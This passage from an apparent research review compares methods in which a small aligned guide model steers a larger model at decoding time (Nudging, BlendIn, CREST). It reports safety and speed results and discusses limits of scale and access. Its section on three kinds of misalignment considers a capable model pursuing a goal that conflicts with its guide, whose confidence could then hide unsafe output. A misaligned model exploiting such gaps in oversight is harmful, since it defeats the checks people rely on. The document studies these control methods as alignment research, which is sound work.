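Every token comes from the large model, so α stays at 1. Because the threat score doesn't depend on token probabilities, CREST can act even when the large model is confident. But it decides only once, near the start, so it would miss harm that emerges later.

Gan and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama guide with three specialised models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, so the guide was larger than the models it steered:

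| Test | Specialised model alone | Nudging | BlendIn | CREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: insecure programs (lower is better) | 18% | 17% | 18% | 14% |
| Mathematics: appropriate answers to safe and unsafe requests | 92% | 95% | 92% | 96% |
| Medicine: refusals of unsafe requests | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The reported 22.2% improvement in coding is relative, since the rate of insecure programs fell from 18% to 14%. In a test of 351 prompts, that is about 14 programs, few enough that chance could explain much of the difference. Results also varied with the settings. The rate of insecure programs ranged from 10% to 19%, and with a Gemma guide the mathematics model scored 91%, slightly below its score without help. On the medical test, CREST turned three unsafe answers into safe ones and three safe answers into unsafe ones, according to the judge.

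CREST's steering had little effect on the models' skill in these tests, changing scores by at most one percentage point. But the coding model solved only 23% of 114 programming problems even without steering, so a small loss would have been hard to detect. CREST took 1.3 times as long as the coding model alone, compared with 2.8 times for BlendIn and 7.0 for Nudging. It is a promising way to keep a guide from interfering with a specialist's wording, but Gan and colleagues did not measure how often it stops harmful text that the model writes confidently.

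### Three kinds of misalignment

How much confidence can help depends on why the capable policy is misaligned. It may simply lack alignment training, as in almost all the language-model experiments. CREST's specialised models also fit this case, because ordinary training on code or mathematics had weakened their earlier safety training. Here the large model's uncertainty is useful to the extent that unaligned choices occur at uncertain tokens.

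A capable policy may instead pursue the wrong goal because it has wrongly inferred what the person wants. Robotics research covers this case well, including work on HERB and on Aronson and Short's arm. Distance-based confidence can be very misleading here. One remedy is Zurek and colleagues' robot, which returns control when no known goal fits. The language-model experiments hardly address this case. A large model that mistakes a question about a child for one about an adult could give the adult dose with complete confidence, and a guide model given the same words might make the same mistake.

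Finally, the capable policy may have a goal that conflicts with the guide's. The closest example in the robotics studies is Nikolaidis and colleagues' adaptive robot, but its designers had chosen its goal as the better one for the task, and it gave way to people who insisted. None of the language-model experiments paired a guide with a large model trained towards an opposing goal. If the two goals conflict, the capable policy's confidence may depend on its goal, so low uncertainty would no longer be evidence that a token is safe to leave unchecked.

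### Limits of scale and access

Most of the language-model experiments paired a guide of a few billion parameters or fewer with a large model of 3 to 70 billion. Zhu and colleagues used a guide of 4 million parameters, but the models it steered had at most 8 billion. Mitchell and colleagues used large models of up to 180 billion. All of these models are far below the frontier of 2026.

A wider gap between the two models could make a guide less useful. Fei and colleagues checked whether small aligned models agree with large ones at the positions where alignment matters. The large aligned model's top-ranked token was among the small one's top three at 58% to 88% of these positions for Llama 2 and Gemma 2, but at only 38% to 47% for OLMo. Their finding that a small guide is enough comes from tests on school arithmetic, science and general knowledge. A small guide that can open an arithmetic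 solution politely may still fail to detect a dangerous step in an expert's protocol.

Calibration could also change. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study, the larger aligned models were better calibrated than the smaller ones but still worse calibrated than their own base versions. The leading models available to the public have generally already had alignment training, so a trigger that works on a base model's uncertainty may work less well on them.

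The methods also need access that a provider may not give. Nudging needs the large model's top probability at each token and a way to make the model continue a partly written answer. BlendIn needs many token probabilities from both models, although Gan and colleagues note that a long list of the most likely tokens can replace the full set. With a short list, such as the top five that Liu and colleagues had for GPT-3.5, the token that would begin a refusal may be missing. MARA and TUSA read the large model's hidden states and CREST changes them, which normally requires running the model on one's own computers. *Weak-to-Strong Search* needs none of this access because the models exchange only text. A company that owns a frontier model could use any of these methods on it, but could also train the model directly.
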